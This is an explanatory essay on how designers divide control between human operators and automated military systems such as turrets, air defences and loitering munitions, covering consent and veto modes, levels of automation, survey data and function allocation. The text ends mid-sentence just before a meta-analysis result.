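# Designing the man-machine relationship in military systems: operator control, task complexity, sensors and law

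## What the designer is arranging: operator, controller and machine

The man-machine relationship in a military system, called the human-machine relationship in newer texts, is the division of control between a human operator and a machine for a given function. A function is one separable job, such as navigating, identifying an object or releasing a weapon. The operator is the person who runs or supervises the system during use, not the developer who built it or the commander who ordered its use. For each function, the designer decides whether the person or the machine does the work, and how far the person can direct the machine or cancel its actions.

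Autonomy here is a system's ability to perform a function with less operator interaction than a manual system needs. It comes in degrees, and many writers treat it as separate from the machine's complexity. The designer works with the same parts in a simple device as in a sophisticated one, and a gun turret has all of them.

### The same turret with and without a controller

Suppose a turret on a pier covers the mouth of a harbour. In the manual version, a gunner sees a boat through a sight, judges where it is heading and turns a handwheel until the barrel points at it. When the boat moves, the gunner sees that the barrel is off target and turns the wheel again. This loop of seeing, judging and turning runs through one person, and the turret moves only when that person moves it.

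In the automated version a controller takes the gunner's place. A controller is the hardware and software that govern a vehicle, sensor or weapon in place of manual operation. A camera or radar measures the bearing of the boat, and a second sensor measures the angle of the turret. The program subtracts one from the other and turns the difference into a command. In the simplest kind of program the command is proportional to the error:

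turning speed = K × (bearing of boat − bearing of turret)

If K is 0.5 per second, the boat is at 40° and the turret is at 30°, the program commands the turret to turn at 5° per second. When the gap has shrunk to 2°, it commands 1° per second. A motor carries out each command, the sensors measure again, and the program computes the next one.

*Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* (McFarland, 2016) uses the control engineering terms "plant" for the equipment under control and "actuator" for the device through which the controller acts on it, such as an electric motor that pivots a gun turret on a signal from the turret's software. Roboticists call the repeating cycle "sense-think-act". McFarland cautions that the verb "decide", which engineers use freely about computers, means only that the computer starts an action according to its programming,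 without a command from the operator. It does not imply anything like human deliberation.

The turret's function is still manual, not autonomous, when the gunner steers with a joystick and a motor supplies the force, because every command comes from the gunner. The relationship changes when the program generates the commands. The operator then acts on the controller rather than directly on the plant, and the designer has to decide what the operator can do through the controller.

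### Four powers over a function

An operator can hold any of four powers over a function: performing it, directing it, approving it and cancelling it.

The gunner at the handwheel is performing the action. Directing means setting goals or limits within which the controller works out the details. An operator might tell the turret to watch the sector between 40° and 110°, to track only objects moving faster than 20 knots, and to stop at dusk, without choosing any particular movement of the barrel. Approving applies to a particular action. For example, the controller aims at a boat and does nothing further until the operator agrees. Cancelling stops an action that would otherwise begin or continue.

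An operator's power to cancel an attack depends on information as much as on a switch. McFarland, in *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, describes direct intervention as receiving information about what the weapon is doing and, if needed, applying manual control. An operator who has a stop button but doesn't know what the turret is targeting can apply manual control but lacks the information to judge whether it is needed.

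Cancelling also differs from taking over. Engineers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) built both into an experimental manipulator arm in the late 1970s. A stop button froze the arm until the operator signalled it to continue, while a pull on the control stick put the operator in direct command. When the operator took over, the stick and the arm were usually in different positions, so the system had to resolve the mismatch first. A turret has the same problem if the gunner grabs a joystick that points left while the barrel points right.

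An operator may have some of these powers without the others. A sentry with a stop button may be able to cancel a turret's action but not direct it, because somebody else set its search sector. The person who launches a homing torpedo directs it by choosing the target, but may have no way to call it back. The operator and controller can also share one function at the same time, as when the gunner aims while the controller steadies the barrel against the wind. When they trade control, one hands the whole job to the other.

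### Consent, veto and unsupervised operation

Under control by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for the operator's approval. Under control by veto, it acts unless the operator stops it in time. In unsupervised operation, the machine acts and the operator cannot intervene.

Consent and veto differ in what happens when the operator does nothing, though on a control panel both may show the same boat, the same recommendation and a single button. If the gunner looks away for ten seconds or a cable fails, a gun that needs consent does not fire, and an attacking boat may get through. Under veto the gun fires, and the boat may turn out to be a fishing vessel. The designer's choice between them determines which of these mistakes will result when the operator is inattentive or disconnected.

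*Presentation at the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2015), by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute, links the three arrangements to phrases that now dominate the debate. A human is "in the loop" when the machine stops and waits for a positive action from the human, "on the loop" when it proceeds but a human can intervene, and "out of the loop" when no human can intervene.

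Operator veto is already common in defensive weapons. Williams and Scharre report in *Autonomous Systems*, a volume for NATO policymakers from about the same time, that at least 30 nations had deployed or were developing such systems. They protect ships, bases and vehicles against rockets and missiles that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The people who supervise these systems work beside the equipment, so they can disable the hardware if the software stops responding.

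*Beyond Levels of Automation* uses the same phrases differently. There, a human "in the loop" controls the system directly, and one "on the loop" supervises it by setting goals and parameters. A specification that requires "a human on the loop" therefore does not establish whether the operator can veto each action or only set goals and parameters. "Consent" and "veto" are safer words for a requirement, because a tester can check what happens when the operator does not respond.

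Sharkey's (2018) *Guideline for the human control of weapons systems* ranks levels of human control over weapons and rules out consent, the level at which a program selects the target and a person approves it. His reason is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without adequate checking, which experiments had found in this type of control. Consent still differs from veto, because the gun cannot fire until a person approves, but a required approval is weak evidence that the person giving it exercised judgement.

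### Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels

The best-known scale of these arrangements comes from undersea engineering. *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978) reviewed how people could control distant underwater vehicles and their mechanical arms. *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2011) recounts that Sheridan and Verplank did not think a fully autonomous robot was feasible for such work at the time, so they offered levels of automation as a way to get some of its benefits.

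Their original table ran to three pages and listed the human's functions beside the computer's, with arrows between them. Most later readers know a condensed list from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000). The middle column below paraphrases that list, and the right-hand column restates each level from the operator's point of view.

| Level | What the computer does | What is left to the operator |
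|---|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no assistance | Every decision and action |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of alternatives | Choosing among all of them |
| 3 | Narrows the set to a few | Choosing among those few |
| 4 | Suggests one alternative | Following the suggestion or not |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the operator approves | Consent |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Veto |
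| 7 | Acts, then always informs the operator | Learning of it afterwards |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the operator only if asked | Asking |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the operator only if the program so determines | Possibly nothing |
| 10 | Decides and does everything, ignoring the operator | Nothing |

Between levels 5 and 6, the operator goes from approving an action to vetoing it. In the condensed wording, the computer at level 5 "executes that suggestion if the human approves", and at level 6 it allows "a restricted time to veto before automatic execution". In the 1978 description of level 6, which Johnson and colleagues reproduce, the computer "informs the human in plenty of time to stop it". A turret that gives the gunner two seconds' warning satisfies the condensed wording but probably not the 1978 description. Johnson and colleagues also noticed that the description implies the operator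 can stop the machine, yet the list of functions beside it includes no stop function.

The levels are points on a continuum, which Parasuraman and colleagues describe as running from fully manual to fully automatic. Level 6 covers a veto period of a minute, ten seconds or half a second, but at half a second the gunner is in practice at level 7, learning about the shot after it is fired. Consent can also vary in scope. An operator may approve each burst, each target, or everything that enters the sector in the next hour, and the last of these is closer to directing the turret than to approving its actions. The sharpest change comes between levels 5 and 6, where the turret goes from holding fire to firing if the operator does nothing.

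According to *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed the levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not, and never intended them as design guidance. Designers used them that way anyway. Johnson and colleagues object that the numbers imply an order of increasing autonomy that may not hold. Suppose nine boats are in the harbour mouth and the turret filters its display to show the gunner only three. The gunner chooses freely among the three, which is only level 3, but the filter has already excluded the other six. A machine that recommended one boat while showing all nine would rank higher but leave the gunner with more control.

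Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, go further and doubt that such frameworks are useful for designing highly automated systems at all. Their doubt is a reason not to treat a level as a prediction of how well people and machine will perform together. The ladder is still useful for the narrower job of stating what happens to one decision when the operator approves, objects or says nothing.

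### Different levels for different functions

The title of the 1978 table, as Johnson and colleagues quote it, limits the levels to one decision, "a single elemental decisive step". A weapon system contains many such steps, and a designer can give them different levels. Williams and Scharre therefore call it meaningless to describe a machine as autonomous or semi-autonomous without naming the task. Their example is a self-driving car, which steers itself from one place to another while a person picks the destination.

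The harbour turret could combine these arrangements:

- Searching the sector: the radar sweeps continuously and nobody approves each sweep.
- Tracking: the controller follows a boat automatically, and the operator can switch it to another.
- Identifying: the program offers the two or three likeliest types of vessel, and the operator chooses.
- Firing: the controller waits for consent.
- Protecting the pier: a cut-out blocks the trigger whenever the barrel points at friendly structures, and the gunner cannot override it.

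No single number describes this turret. It would be misleading to call it a level 5 system because firing needs consent, since the gunner consents on the strength of what the search and tracking functions have put on the screen. (Parasuraman and colleagues sort such functions by stage of information processing.)

Designers need to define the boundaries of each function as carefully as they set its level. Johnson and colleagues point out that almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if one defines its task narrowly enough. One can also define operator control narrowly. A requirement that "the operator controls firing" may cover the choice of target, or only pulling the trigger on a target that the program chose. CNAS makes this distinction for existing homing missiles. They steer themselves after launch with no further human control, but a person has launched them at a specific target.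 A weapon that selected its own target would perform a different task, but might be no more intelligent than the missile.

### What still constrains an unsupervised machine

When the operator steps back from a function, other people's decisions continue to shape what the machine does. CNAS points out that a human would still put an autonomous weapon into operation, and that the weapon would run under programming and rules of engagement that humans had written. Williams and Scharre describe control over the choice of target shifting from the fighter on the battlefield to the engineers, testers and evaluators who set the specifications in advance. McFarland's 2016 article similarly concludes that both control of legally regulated decisions and responsibility for them move towards the people who develop and deploy the system.

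Physical limits also constrain the machine, whatever its software does. A drone comes down when its fuel runs out. If the harbour turret holds 200 rounds and uses 20 on each engagement, it can carry out ten engagements before somebody has to reload it. Limits written into the program are more flexible, but they depend on accurate measurements. An instruction to hold fire outside the sector fails if the bearing sensor is wrong, while a steel stop on the turret ring does not depend on the sensor.

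None of these measures restores the operator's ability to judge a particular boat before firing. A magazine limits how many times the turret can fire but has no bearing on whether a particular shot is right. The developer writes rules for kinds of boat, perhaps years ahead, and never sees the boat that eventually enters the harbour.

The MIT manipulator shows the difference on a harmless task. Its operator could record a short program for taking a nut off a bolt, in which the arm gripped the nut, turned it half a circle, pulled, and measured the resistance. High resistance meant the nut was still on the thread, so the arm let go and started again. The operator could then leave the arm to work alone, and each turn followed instructions that a person had chosen. But those instructions did not cover a seized nut, so the arm would have kept turning and pulling until someone noticed and pressed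 stop.

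## Deciding whether control can be set apart from complexity

Comparisons like the one between the MIT arm and NASA's early Mars rovers lead many writers to treat operator control and complexity as separate choices. The arm, which would have gone on turning a seized nut, was a crude machine with nobody directing it. The rovers were far more capable but had much less freedom. *The Seven Deadly Myths of “Autonomous Systems”* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) recounts that NASA did not fully trust the rovers to act alone, because a failure would have cost so much, and had a sizeable team of engineers manage them in detail.

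If control and complexity are separate, a designer can require the harbour gunner to approve every shot, then install the best image recognition available without reconsidering that requirement. If they are not, better image recognition may change how much control that approval gives the gunner, even though the gunner still approves every shot.

### Versions of the independence claim

McFarland separates control from complexity most plainly. *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems* defines autonomy by the machine's relation to its operator, regardless of the task or how the machine performs it. McFarland quotes the roboticists Michael Goodrich and Alan Schultz, who describe a highly autonomous system as one that people can neglect for a long time. By that standard, a channel buoy that lights its lamp every dusk for five years unattended is more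 autonomous than a fighter aircraft under its pilot's constant control.

Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, divide autonomy into three dimensions that they call independent: the command-and-control relationship between human and machine, the complexity of the machine, and the type of decision the machine takes over. For example, a toaster and a mine both use simple mechanical switches and run without human intervention once activated. They match in control and complexity, but their risks differ enormously because their tasks do. Scharre (2015), in *Between a Roomba and a Terminator*, adds that a machine with more sophisticated reasoning does not necessarily take over more tasks from people. A harbour turret, for example, might gain a program that distinguishes a trawler from a patrol boat and still fire only with the gunner's consent.

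The words used to describe a machine's complexity have no clear boundaries between them. According to Scharre and Horowitz, "automatic" usually means a simple mechanical response, like that of a tripwire, and "automated" means a more elaborate system of rules. Some writers keep "autonomous" for machines that learn or direct themselves in ways nobody could predict directly from the code. This last usage makes it harder to defend the claim that control is independent of complexity, because it makes unpredictability part of what complexity means, and an operator needs to predict a machine to control it.

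The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) turned a similar separation into a measuring scheme. Its framework, Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems (ALFUS), puts human independence, mission complexity and environmental complexity on separate axes. Environmental complexity is how varied, changeable and uncertain the surroundings are that the system must sense and respond to. Suppose the turret tracks a single boat across an empty harbour, and a week later tracks a similar boat through a regatta. The mission and the gunner's role are the same, but the surroundings are much harder to deal with. Separate axes let a designer record that change, but the quantities may still be correlated, as height and weight are.

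Bradshaw and colleagues distinguish self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to take care of itself, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. A machine with little of either burdens its operators. They call it over-trust to give a machine more freedom than its competence warrants and under-reliance to give it less, and they class the treatment of the Mars rovers as under-reliance. The distinction clears up an ambiguity in the definition that McFarland quotes, since people may be able to neglect a machine either because it works well without help or only because nobody has set it to stop and request input. Bradshaw and colleagues want designers to raise self-sufficiency and self-directedness together and keep them in balance as circumstances change, rather than set them at will.

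Control and complexity can be independent in a weak or a strong sense. They are conceptually independent if designers can build any combination of the two. They are practically independent only if, in every combination, the operator can also exercise the control that the design assigns. The existence of a weapon is good evidence for conceptual independence, but showing practical independence requires evidence about what happens when people use the weapon.

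### Real weapons in each combination

The table below sorts existing weapons by how they select and attack a target. A machine counts as simple here if it applies fixed tests to a few measurements, and as complex if it has to interpret images or sort many objects at once.

| | Operator approves each attack or can stop the weapon | Operator cannot intervene once the weapon is active |
|---|---|---|
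| **Simple** | Remotely piloted aircraft; Phalanx gun | Land mine; Harpy loitering munition |
| **Complex** | Aegis combat system; SGR-A1 sentry (exact mode disputed) | Dual-Mode Brimstone missile, when fired without laser guidance |

Boulanin and Verbruggen (2017), in *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reduce the landmine to a single rule, which is to detonate if the weight on it falls between two set values. The rules for the Phalanx, a radar-directed gun that protects ships at short range, are only slightly more complex. Its program checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path will hit the defended point, and whether its speed is within limits that the crew can adjust. Yet a crew supervises the Phalanx and can stop it, while nobody supervises the mine.

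The remotely piloted aircraft is placed among simple machines because the machine contributes little to the use of weapons. Scharre and Horowitz describe such aircraft as having relatively little automation, with a person in control of any use of weapons at all times. However, Scharre counted the MQ-1C Gray Eagle among highly automated aircraft, and it would move to the lower row if the table were about navigation rather than the use of weapons.

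Harpy is an Israeli loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area, searches for radars that match its stored criteria, and dives into one when it finds it. Scharre and Horowitz compare it with the HARM, an American missile that also homes on radars. Harpy has a range of 500 kilometres and a top speed of 185 kilometres per hour, so it can stay up for at least 2.7 hours. The HARM has a range of 90 kilometres and flies at more than 1,200 kilometres per hour, so it has about four and a half minutes. A HARM is therefore useless unless somebody launches it at a particular radar, while a person can launch a Harpy without knowing of any particular radar.

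As CNAS noted, a weapon that selects its own target may be no more intelligent than a homing missile. But Harpy's freedom also exposes it to a more demanding environment, because a seeker that searches a wide area for hours can encounter many more objects than one that is airborne for a few minutes.

Brimstone is a British missile that the operator can assign to an area instead of a specific target. It searches that area for armoured vehicles and can reportedly recognise buses, cars and buildings as invalid targets from high-resolution radar images. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, it has no mode in which it waits for approval after launch, although an operator can choose to guide it with a laser. The operator assesses before launch whether the area contains civilians or friendly forces.

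The SGR-A1 is a South Korean sentry gun that Samsung developed for guarding borders. Scharre and Horowitz found that some sources say it can fire on its own under human supervision, while others say a person must authorise each shot. Boulanin and Verbruggen support the second account, writing that the gun reportedly alerts an operator when it detects a person, and the operator then takes over. They add that the armed forces had retired it by 2017. Observers who agree about the gun's purpose and hardware can evidently still disagree about whether it needs a person's authorisation to fire, and a description of the hardware would not settle the question.

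### One machine with several modes

Comparing different weapons leaves room for doubt, because a mine and a missile differ in many ways besides supervision. Systems with selectable modes are better evidence, since the machine stays largely the same while control changes. (Engineers sometimes call this "sliding autonomy".)

The clearest case is the Super aEgis II, a sentry gun from the South Korean company DODAAM. Boulanin and Verbruggen report that the original design did every step from detection to firing by itself. Prospective customers worried that it might make mistakes and asked for safeguards, so DODAAM revised it to offer three modes: consent, veto and unsupervised operation. In the consent mode, the operator must enter a password to unlock the gun and then fire it by hand. The same cameras and gun can serve all three modes.

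DODAAM, the gun's manufacturer, said every customer had set it to require a person's input. Its account supports two conclusions. The first is that the company could build the same sentry with close, loose or no human control. The second is that customers, who could choose any of these, accepted only close control, partly because they doubted that the machine could tell when to shoot. The sentry recognises people mainly by heat and movement and cannot distinguish a soldier from a civilian.

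Air defence systems typically offer both consent and veto. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, the choice between them for Patriot, an American missile defence system, depends on the nature and imminence of the threat. The US Navy's Aegis, which coordinates a ship's sensors and weapons, has a fully automatic mode reserved for self-defence against anti-ship cruise missiles. When the crew selects that mode, they have less time, but the radar and software are no more complex.

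Control can also depend on the vehicle that carries a system. Israel's Trophy protects armoured vehicles by shooting down incoming rockets and missiles. On a crewed vehicle it works automatically, but the crew can override it or switch it off. Published details suggest that on an uncrewed vehicle it shuts itself down if the link to the remote operator fails.

The Harop, an upgraded Harpy, is a less clear example. It has an unsupervised mode and a mode in which an operator can abort the attack until a few seconds before impact, but Boulanin and Verbruggen describe different sensors and targets for the two. Unsupervised loitering weapons of this family use a seeker that detects radar emissions, and they seem to be used only against air defences. Against targets such as armoured vehicles, the weapon relies on optical and infrared sensors, and an operator follows the attack. In practice, then,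 changing the mode also changes what the machine has to recognise, and recognition is easier in the unsupervised mode.

These cases show that a machine's complexity does not dictate one form of control. They provide much less evidence of how well an operator performs in each mode, because a mode switch shows only that the machine was built with more than one mode.

### What SIPRI counted in 2017

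Boulanin and Verbruggen also tried to find out how common each arrangement was. They compiled a dataset of weapons and unarmed military robots with at least one autonomous function, in service or under development in twelve countries among the largest arms producers. They used open sources, including company websites, defence publications, interviews and YouTube videos. They aimed for at least three independent sources on each system but could not always find or verify the details, so they colour-coded each entry by reliability.

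By April 2017 the dataset held 381 systems, of which 175 carried weapons, 195 did not, and 11 were unclear. Development was complete for 225 of them and continuing for 131. The commonest use of autonomy was movement, in 277 systems. At least 154 used it for some part of targeting, and these divide as follows:

- 50 helped find, track or select targets but left the decision to attack to an operator.
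- 49 could attack without an operator's direct involvement.
- 31 helped with targeting, but the sources did not settle whether they could also attack unaided. Most of these were air defence systems.
- 24 were surveillance systems that pass target information to others. All but one were unarmed, and the status of the last was unknown.

Of the 130 systems that remain when surveillance systems are excluded, at least 49 (38 per cent) and possibly as many as 80 (62 per cent) could attack unaided. The gap between these figures is wide because, as with the SGR-A1, open sources describe radars and ranges more readily than control arrangements.

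These are counts of models, so a gun used by dozens of navies counts once, the same as a prototype. They exclude guided munitions, which would have needed their own study, though the authors discuss some examples separately. The figures are historical and cannot serve as an inventory of present arsenals, so the association between kinds of weapon and kinds of supervision is more useful.

| Class | What the survey found | Usual supervision |
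|---|---|---|
| Air defence | At least 89 countries had such systems | Consent or veto, always with a crew supervising |
| Active protection of vehicles | 17 models, 7 of them in use | Fully automatic sequence; a crew on board can switch it off |
| Robotic sentry guns | 3 models, 1 of them retired | Operator takes over after detection |
| Loitering weapons | 4 operational models could find and attack targets unaided | Remote operation for most models; of the 4, Harpy ran unsupervised and 3 offered a choice |

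Machine complexity explains little of this pattern. Supervision in 2017 was more closely related to how fast the threat was and how hard it was to recognise. Active protection systems identify threats much as the Phalanx does, by speed and trajectory, but they leave people even less scope to intervene because a rocket fired from nearby arrives too quickly for anyone to authorise or supervise the response. People fire sentry guns, whose targets are slower but far harder to judge. The unsupervised loitering weapons search for radars, which they can recognise by their emissions.

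That is a reason to treat control as separate from the complexity of the machine, but a reason not to treat it as separate from the complexity of the environment.

### How complexity can weaken control

Critics of the claim that control is independent of complexity can accept all the modes of control and all the examples. They argue that complexity makes a given kind of control less effective because it makes the machine harder to predict, gives the operator more to handle in the time left to judge and act, and turns the veto into a formality.

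Predictability is the most general of these problems. Anthony Finn and Steve Scheding, whom McFarland quotes in *Factors shaping the legal implications of increasingly autonomous military systems*, write that the overall state of a system becomes harder to predict as its autonomy increases. Extra rules might have this effect because they multiply the possible combinations of results. A controller that applies three yes-or-no tests has eight combinations, and a reviewer can examine them all, but one that applies twenty has 1,048,576. The operator of such a machine may be able to veto each action and still not know clearly enough what to expect to notice when an action is wrong.

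Learning systems add a further difficulty because people can observe a trained recognition program's inputs and outputs but have trouble following how it gets from one to the other. Its errors may also be unlike human ones. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite an experiment in which researchers imperceptibly altered a picture of a lion, and the software labelled it a library. An operator cannot anticipate such a mistake by asking what would confuse a person. In 2017 Boulanin and Verbruggen found machine learning for target recognition only in experimental work, partly for this reason, so their survey contains no record of how operators coped with it in the field.

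The decision window shrinks when a more capable machine handles more objects at once. The Russian S-400 air defence system can reportedly track over 300 targets and engage more than 36 simultaneously, more than one person could examine individually. In a 2016 US Navy exercise, a single operator supervised 13 boats that worked together to surround and harass another vessel. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that researchers assume that, as such groups grow, controlling the group as a whole becomes more practical than controlling its individual members. The operator would then set goals for the group instead of consenting to each action, even if nobody had intended to weaken the operator's role.

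Scharre and Horowitz, who defend independence, concede that when defensive systems must react very fast, supervisors may be unable to intervene before an inappropriate engagement occurs, though they can stop the system from continuing. This limited veto is still worth having, particularly since the supervisors work beside the equipment. Operators with more time can fail too, as the accidents involving Patriot batteries and the USS *Vincennes* suggest.

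Bradshaw and colleagues add a problem that remains even when a machine is capable enough to justify its autonomy. They place it in the corner of their diagram where self-sufficiency and self-directedness are both high. People who work with such a machine may not understand what it is doing, why, or when it will finish, so they cannot predict or redirect it. David Woods, a co-author, calls this "strong silent automation". Their remedy is to make the machine signal its state and planned actions to the people around it, which suggests that people lose control because a capable machine does not communicate, and that design can reduce this loss.

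The objection goes too far if it treats all complexity as a threat to control. A landmine's mechanism is easy to predict, but it is too simple to tell a military lorry from a school bus. A missile that can recognise a bus as an invalid target is more complex and may come closer to what its user intended. Scharre and Horowitz similarly argue that guided weapons have increased human control over force, because militaries can now aim at one building where they once bombed whole cities. Their argument applies to weapons that help to hit a target a person has chosen, not to weapons that select their own.

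Even a simple machine can act too fast for its operator to have a useful veto. The active protection systems, for example, apply simple tests but leave no time for a veto.

### Which kind of independence the evidence supports

There is strong evidence that control and complexity are conceptually independent. Real weapons occupy all four cells of the table, and a single gun, the Super aEgis II, covers the whole range of supervision. Designers therefore still have a choice about operator control when a machine is sophisticated, and they can't infer that somebody must be supervising a machine because its mechanism is simple.

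The case for treating control and complexity as independent is weaker in practice. Even writers who call the dimensions independent describe conditions under which some combinations do not work. Scharre proposes that designers aim for "operationally-relevant autonomy", enough to do the job, and makes the amount depend on the mission, the environment and communications. In 2015, he judged that undersea vehicles could already carry out missions without direct supervision because there are few obstacles underwater, but that ground vehicles without communications were not quite ready to find their way among obstacles and people. An engineer could have built an unsupervised vehicle for either setting, but only the undersea one would have performed acceptably.

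Automatic target recognition shows the same dependence when the machine stays the same. Boulanin and Verbruggen cite a review which found that it performs reliably in good weather against an uncluttered background, but that false detections rise significantly in worse weather or against a cluttered background. Suppose the harbour turret's program wrongly flags 1% of harmless boats on a clear day and 20% during a regatta in the rain. If 100 harmless boats pass on each day, the gunner has to reject one false alarm on the first day and twenty on the second. Approving targets is much harder on the second day, although the gunner's formal power and the program's complexity are unchanged.

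Communication delays can instead force designers to give up human control. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that NASA designed its Remote Agent software to run a distant spacecraft with no human in the loop, because commands from Earth would have arrived too late to deal with urgent problems. Yet NASA kept its rovers under tight control, even though they were capable. Delay and the consequences of failure explain this difference better than complexity does.

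The combinations that armed forces have avoided are limited evidence. Germany, the United Kingdom and the United States all began developing loitering weapons with fully autonomous attack modes and then abandoned them. Boulanin and Verbruggen attribute this to technical problems, cost and controversy over autonomous targeting; the US Air Force was reportedly reluctant to own a weapon that it could not control at all times. A combination may be missing because it fails, because it costs too much or because nobody wants to be responsible for it. Surveys of existing systems cannot separate these reasons, so the case against practical independence rests more on the mechanisms of delay, clutter and unpredictability than on the gaps in the table.

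Those mechanisms also let the designer make a given form of control workable again by narrowing the environment, without simplifying the machine. Air defence crews do this when they load the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft and mark zones where it is safe to fire. For the harbour turret, the equivalent might be a closed channel with no civilian traffic at night. A requirement for operator consent should therefore name the conditions in which the gunner can exercise it, such as the number of boats and the visibility, so that a reviewer knows when to reconsider the choice.

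## Dividing the mission into functions and assigning each one

A requirement for operator consent applies to a single function, so designers must separate a mission's functions before they can write the requirement. Engineers call this work function allocation. The designer lists the functions and what the performer of each one must know and decide, then assigns each function a performer and a supervisor. Finally, the designer checks how the functions depend on each other, and often has to start again because a function that seems easy to hand to a machine may supply information that a person needs for a different one.

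A hypothetical harbour needs defending against small, uncrewed attack boats that carry explosives. A shore radar and several cameras watch the approaches. Software combines their measurements and classifies each approaching boat. A small, uncrewed interceptor craft waits at the pier and can go out to destroy an attack boat. One operator is on watch and can reach the commander by radio. Fishing boats, ferries and yachts use the same water, and the commander allows the interceptor to be used only against boats with nobody aboard.

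### Breaking the mission down

"Stop an attack boat" is too large a function to assign. It includes detecting the boat, tracking it, classifying it, warning it, judging whether it is attacking, choosing a response, launching the interceptor and steering it. These jobs require different information. The software needs the boat's size, speed, course and image to classify it into one of a few categories. Whoever chooses to launch also needs to know whether anyone is aboard, whether the boat has answered a warning, what lies behind it and how long the decision can wait.

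A designer who writes a single function called "engage hostile boats" has given the launch decision to whatever classifies the boats, perhaps without noticing. The Defense Science Board, which advises the US Secretary of Defense, found in *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) that designers had often divided work between computer and operator implicitly, without examining the effects on users or staffing costs. A workable rule is to keep splitting a function as long as its parts need different information or could go to different performers.

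### Lists of what people and machines do best

The oldest way to decide whether a person or a machine should perform a function is to consult a fixed list of each one's strengths. The psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues drew up the best-known list in 1951, for air traffic control. They credited people with perceiving patterns, improvising and exercising judgement, and machines with speed, precision and tireless repetition. By this method, the harbour's radar and software would watch every bearing all night, and the operator would judge the intent behind a boat's movements.

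That is a reasonable first draft, but such lists go out of date. Software that recognises boats in pictures now does a job that Fitts would have given to a person. Many functions also have no single best performer. Bradshaw and colleagues recount that researchers first reserved some tasks for people, such as those needing sophisticated judgement, and others for machines, such as those needing extremely precise movement. For tasks that either could do, the researchers proposed software that would assign each one to whoever was available. They later realised that people and machines share many functions, so the designer has to consider how their efforts combine or conflict.

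Bradshaw and colleagues also criticise the assumption behind the lists, known to researchers as the substitution myth, that a machine can take over a person's task without changing anything else. With classification software, the harbour operator still has to look at boats and must also check the software's labels, which requires some knowledge of when it makes mistakes. The saving in effort may not last either. David Woods and Erik Hollnagel observed that organisations exploit every improvement to demand more work at a faster pace, which they called the law of stretched systems. A commander who sees that the software has made the watch easier might give the same operator a second channel to cover, although the designer had divided the functions for one.

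### A level for each stage

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, replaced the list with a model of how work proceeds. They divided it into four stages, and the designer chooses a level of automation for each:

- Information acquisition: sensing the surroundings and filtering what the sensors pick up. In the harbour, the radar sweeps and the cameras turn towards a contact.
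- Information analysis: combining measurements into an assessment or prediction. The software labels a boat and projects its course.
- Decision selection: choosing among possible actions. Somebody or something picks the boat to intercept.
- Action implementation: carrying out the choice. The interceptor leaves the pier and steers to the target.

The levels of automation at different stages are largely independent. Classification can be fully automatic while the choice that follows is entirely human, or an operator's classification could trigger an automatic launch. In the second case, the operator does the analysis but has no separate opportunity to decide whether to launch.

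The designer proposes a level of automation for each stage and examines its likely effect on the people involved. The primary criteria are mental workload, situation awareness (knowing what is going on and what is likely to happen next), complacency and loss of skill. The secondary criteria include the reliability of the automation and the consequences of a wrong decision or action. If a level does badly, the designer changes it and goes through the criteria again.

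Suppose the designer considers letting the software pick the boat to intercept. This would reduce the operator's workload, but an operator who no longer has to compare the boats may know less about them. If the software chooses well for six months, the operator may stop checking its choices, and will have had no practice in making them. The secondary criteria matter a great deal here because a wrong choice could kill a fishing crew. A designer would probably return the choice to the operator and leave the projection of courses automatic.

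Parasuraman and colleagues describe their model as an objective basis for such decisions. It gives a designer and a reviewer the same things to consider, but they can still disagree about how much loss of skill to accept for a lighter workload.

NASA engineers working on flight management software for a future spacecraft tried to make the choice more systematic. In *Methods for Determining the Level of Autonomy to Design into a Human Spaceflight Vehicle* (2003), Proud, Hart and Mrozinski complained that existing tests compared how intelligent finished systems were, when a designer needs to know how autonomous each function should be. They wrote that NASA had left most decisions in the Apollo and Space Shuttle programmes to controllers on the ground because computers were limited and time or money was short.

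Proud and colleagues sort functions into observing, orienting, deciding and acting, terms borrowed from the military strategist John Boyd. Each category has its own scale of eight levels. At level 3 on the acting scale, the computer waits for human approval. At level 4 it gives the human a preset time to veto the action, and at level 5 that time varies with the situation. At level 6 it acts and informs the human, who can override it only after execution. Each level means something different in each category, and Proud and colleagues warn that a 5 for acting does not bring the same costs or training needs as a 5 for orienting.

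Designers, programmers and operators answer a questionnaire about each function, modelled on the one test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. The first version combined all the answers into one recommended level of automation. The team later saw this as a major flaw, because it mixed how far people would trust the automation with whether it was worth its cost. Users may refuse to rely on a cheap, capable system, or may fully trust one that costs too much to build. Whichever of the two factors supports less automation should therefore set the limit. NASA went on to create a Function-specific Level of Autonomy and Automation Tool, which *Methodology for prototyping increased levels of automation for spacecraft rendezvous functions* describes in connection with a later spacecraft, the Crew Exploration Vehicle.

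### When automation moves into choosing the action

Experiments support the caution about letting software pick the boat. In 2014, researchers in Germany and the United States published a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation on the same kind of task. They counted a degree as higher if the automation worked at a higher level, extended to a later stage, or both.

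Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers worked with rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the conditions by degree of automation and again by result, and treated differences that were not statistically significant as ties. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings. It is +1 when the rankings agree completely, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. The averages were as follows:

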